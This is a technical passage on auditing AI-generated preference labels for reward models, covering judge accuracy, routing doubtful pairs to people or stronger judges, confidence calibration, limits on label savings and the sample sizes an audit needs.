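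The finding that plain model labelling adds little may be out of date. The models that labelled the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues later combined the verdicts of all the models they had used, including newer ones with web search. The combined verdicts averaged 86.0 across the benchmarks, about the same as the 85.8 of their main 8-billion-parameter reward model, but did better on two benchmarks with known correct answers, scoring 89.6 and 87.8 against 83.4 and 80.0. The researchers could not afford to label millions of pairs this way. A pipeline with current judges and search might therefore need fewer human labels, at least for questions of fact, mathematics and code.

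### Sending people the doubtful pairs

If people can read only some of the pairs, it makes sense for them to read the ones most likely to be wrong. In Chang and colleagues' data, if people had corrected the 46 vetoed pairs instead of discarding them, they would have fixed 24 wrong labels and raised the accuracy of all 150 pairs from 73% to 89%. Correcting 46 random pairs would have fixed about 12 labels and raised accuracy to about 82%. But 16 of the 40 wrong labels were in pairs that both judges had approved, so people who read only the vetoed pairs would have missed them.

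In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that sends each pair to either a person or a model, and they report better annotation quality. Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, mixed human and model data without matching pairs to the better labeller. Doubtful cases can also go to a stronger model instead of a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* does this during reinforcement learning, where a reward model is fast but unreliable on unfamiliar answers and a strong judge takes too much compute to use every time.

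All of these methods need a way to tell which verdicts are doubtful. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that judges are overconfident, whether they state their confidence in words or the researchers read it from the probabilities of their answers. The researchers instead prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a few example labels from a different person or a different set of prompts. They treated disagreement among these "simulated annotators" as a sign of low confidence.

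Jung and colleagues use about 500 pairs with human labels to set how confident the judge must be to decide a pair. They begin with a very strict threshold, so that the judge decides only the pairs on which its confidence is highest. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the judge's disagreement with people could exceed a chosen limit. Because the observed disagreement rate may be low by chance, they compare its upper confidence bound with the limit. If 300 pairs pass a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 30 of them, the observed rate is 10% but the upper bound is about 13%, so the threshold satisfies a limit of 15% but not one of 10%.

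A cheap judge labels the pairs it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. If the strongest judge is still unsure about a pair, that pair gets no label. The table shows results with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo as the judges, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, target 85%: pairs judged | Splits that met the target | Summaries, target 90%: pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
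|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold without an allowance for chance | 60.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, tested threshold | 63.2% | 91.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method met its target in about nine out of ten splits, as designed. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgements. These judge models are old, but the procedure works with any judge.

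With the 85% target, the method would label about 63,000 of 100,000 similar pairs and leave 37,000 for people. Up to about 9,500 of the accepted labels could still differ from human verdicts, because the guarantee covers the average of the accepted pairs and not each one. The guarantee also assumes that the 500 human-labelled pairs resemble the rest. When Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on answers from one group of models and tested it on answers from another, it still met the target more than 90% of the time. Successive drafts by one model might be a harder test and would need their own human labels.

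Human labels on the remaining pairs would also be less certain. Annotators sided with the majority 90.2% of the time on pairs the judges accepted and 81.5% of the time on pairs the judges left undecided. Some of these undecided pairs are ties or matters of taste, so the developer should either have several people read each one or drop it. Dropping all of them would remove many close comparisons from the dataset.

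### How much human labelling a judge can save

An auditor can estimate a dataset's accuracy by having people check a small sample and a model check everything. The human sample shows how far the model's verdicts are off on average, and the auditor subtracts that error from the model's estimate for the whole dataset. The result is unbiased, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the checking model is no more accurate than the model it checks.

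The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the human verdicts and the checking model's verdicts. With an unlimited number of model verdicts, the best correction reduces the variance of the estimate to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where s is 1 if a label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and n is the number of human-checked pairs. Without the model, the variance would be Var(s)/n. The model's help is therefore worth a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²) in human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the checker is no more accurate than the labeller, so the factor is at most two.

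The saving in human labels can easily be smaller. If the labeller and the checker are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, ρ² is about 0.33, and an audit that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs about 670. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings above a factor of two were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

Human labels are still needed even when a checker has a high agreement rate with people. If it agrees with them on 85% of items, its estimate of a model's accuracy can still be off by up to 15 points in either direction, depending on whether its mistakes mostly go one way. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in which every model tested is right whenever the checker is right. Better models are right more often where the checker is wrong, so the checker ranks the models in exactly the reverse order.

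The theorem is about measuring accuracy and does not limit how many training labels a model can supply. In the Skywork pipeline, about 100,000 human labels helped select 26 million pairs. But a developer can't then measure the accuracy of those 26 million labels using a similar model and only a handful of human checks.

### How many pairs people should read

For a random sample, the margin of error depends on the number of pairs people read and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If a share p of the labels is right, the number of pairs needed for a 95% margin of m is

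$$n=p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2.$$

With 150 pairs and an accuracy of 73%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which matches the interval of 66% to 80% that Chang and colleagues report for their unfiltered data. The table gives the sample sizes for an accuracy near 80%.

| Margin of error | Pairs to read |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | About 60 |
| ±5 points | About 250 |
| ±3 points | About 680 |
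| ±1 point | About 6,150 |

Comparing two labelling methods takes a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 83% accuracy, an auditor would need about 2,600 pairs for each method, or fewer if both methods label the same pairs. The margins of error cover only the random variation in which pairs are sampled. If the readers make mistakes, a larger sample narrows the margin but doesn't remove the error those mistakes cause.

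The sample has to be random, or the auditor has to correct for how it was drawn. In the data from Chang and colleagues, 61% of the pairs that the first judge vetoed had wrong labels, compared with 27% of all pairs, so someone who read only the vetoed pairs would overestimate the dataset's error rate. To avoid this and still concentrate on the doubtful pairs, the auditor can sample vetoed and approved pairs separately, then weight each group's error rate by its share of the dataset.

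A random sample can easily miss rare faults. If one pair in a thousand contains dangerous advice marked as chosen, a dataset of a million pairs would contain a thousand such pairs, but a sample of 680 has about an even chance of containing none. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires a sample of about 3,000. Targeted searches, like the sorting by score that exposed the UltraFeedback bug, work better for such faults.

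People checking the labels can also overlook a fault that many pairs share, because each wrong label may look like an ordinary mistake or a matter of taste. If a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and always errs in favour of the longer answer, people checking a sample of 680 pairs would find about 136 wrong labels, but the accuracy figure alone would not show what the errors have in common. Recording which answer is longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable takes little extra time and would make the pattern obvious. Finding out which kinds of prompt are missing requires a separate count of what the dataset covers.

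The hardest faults to find are those that fool both the model judge and the human readers, such as a false date in a confident answer. The Skywork experiment suggests that people who see only the conversation and the answers will miss many of them. Deliberately swapping some labels would show how many errors the readers miss, and a model auditor needs the same test.
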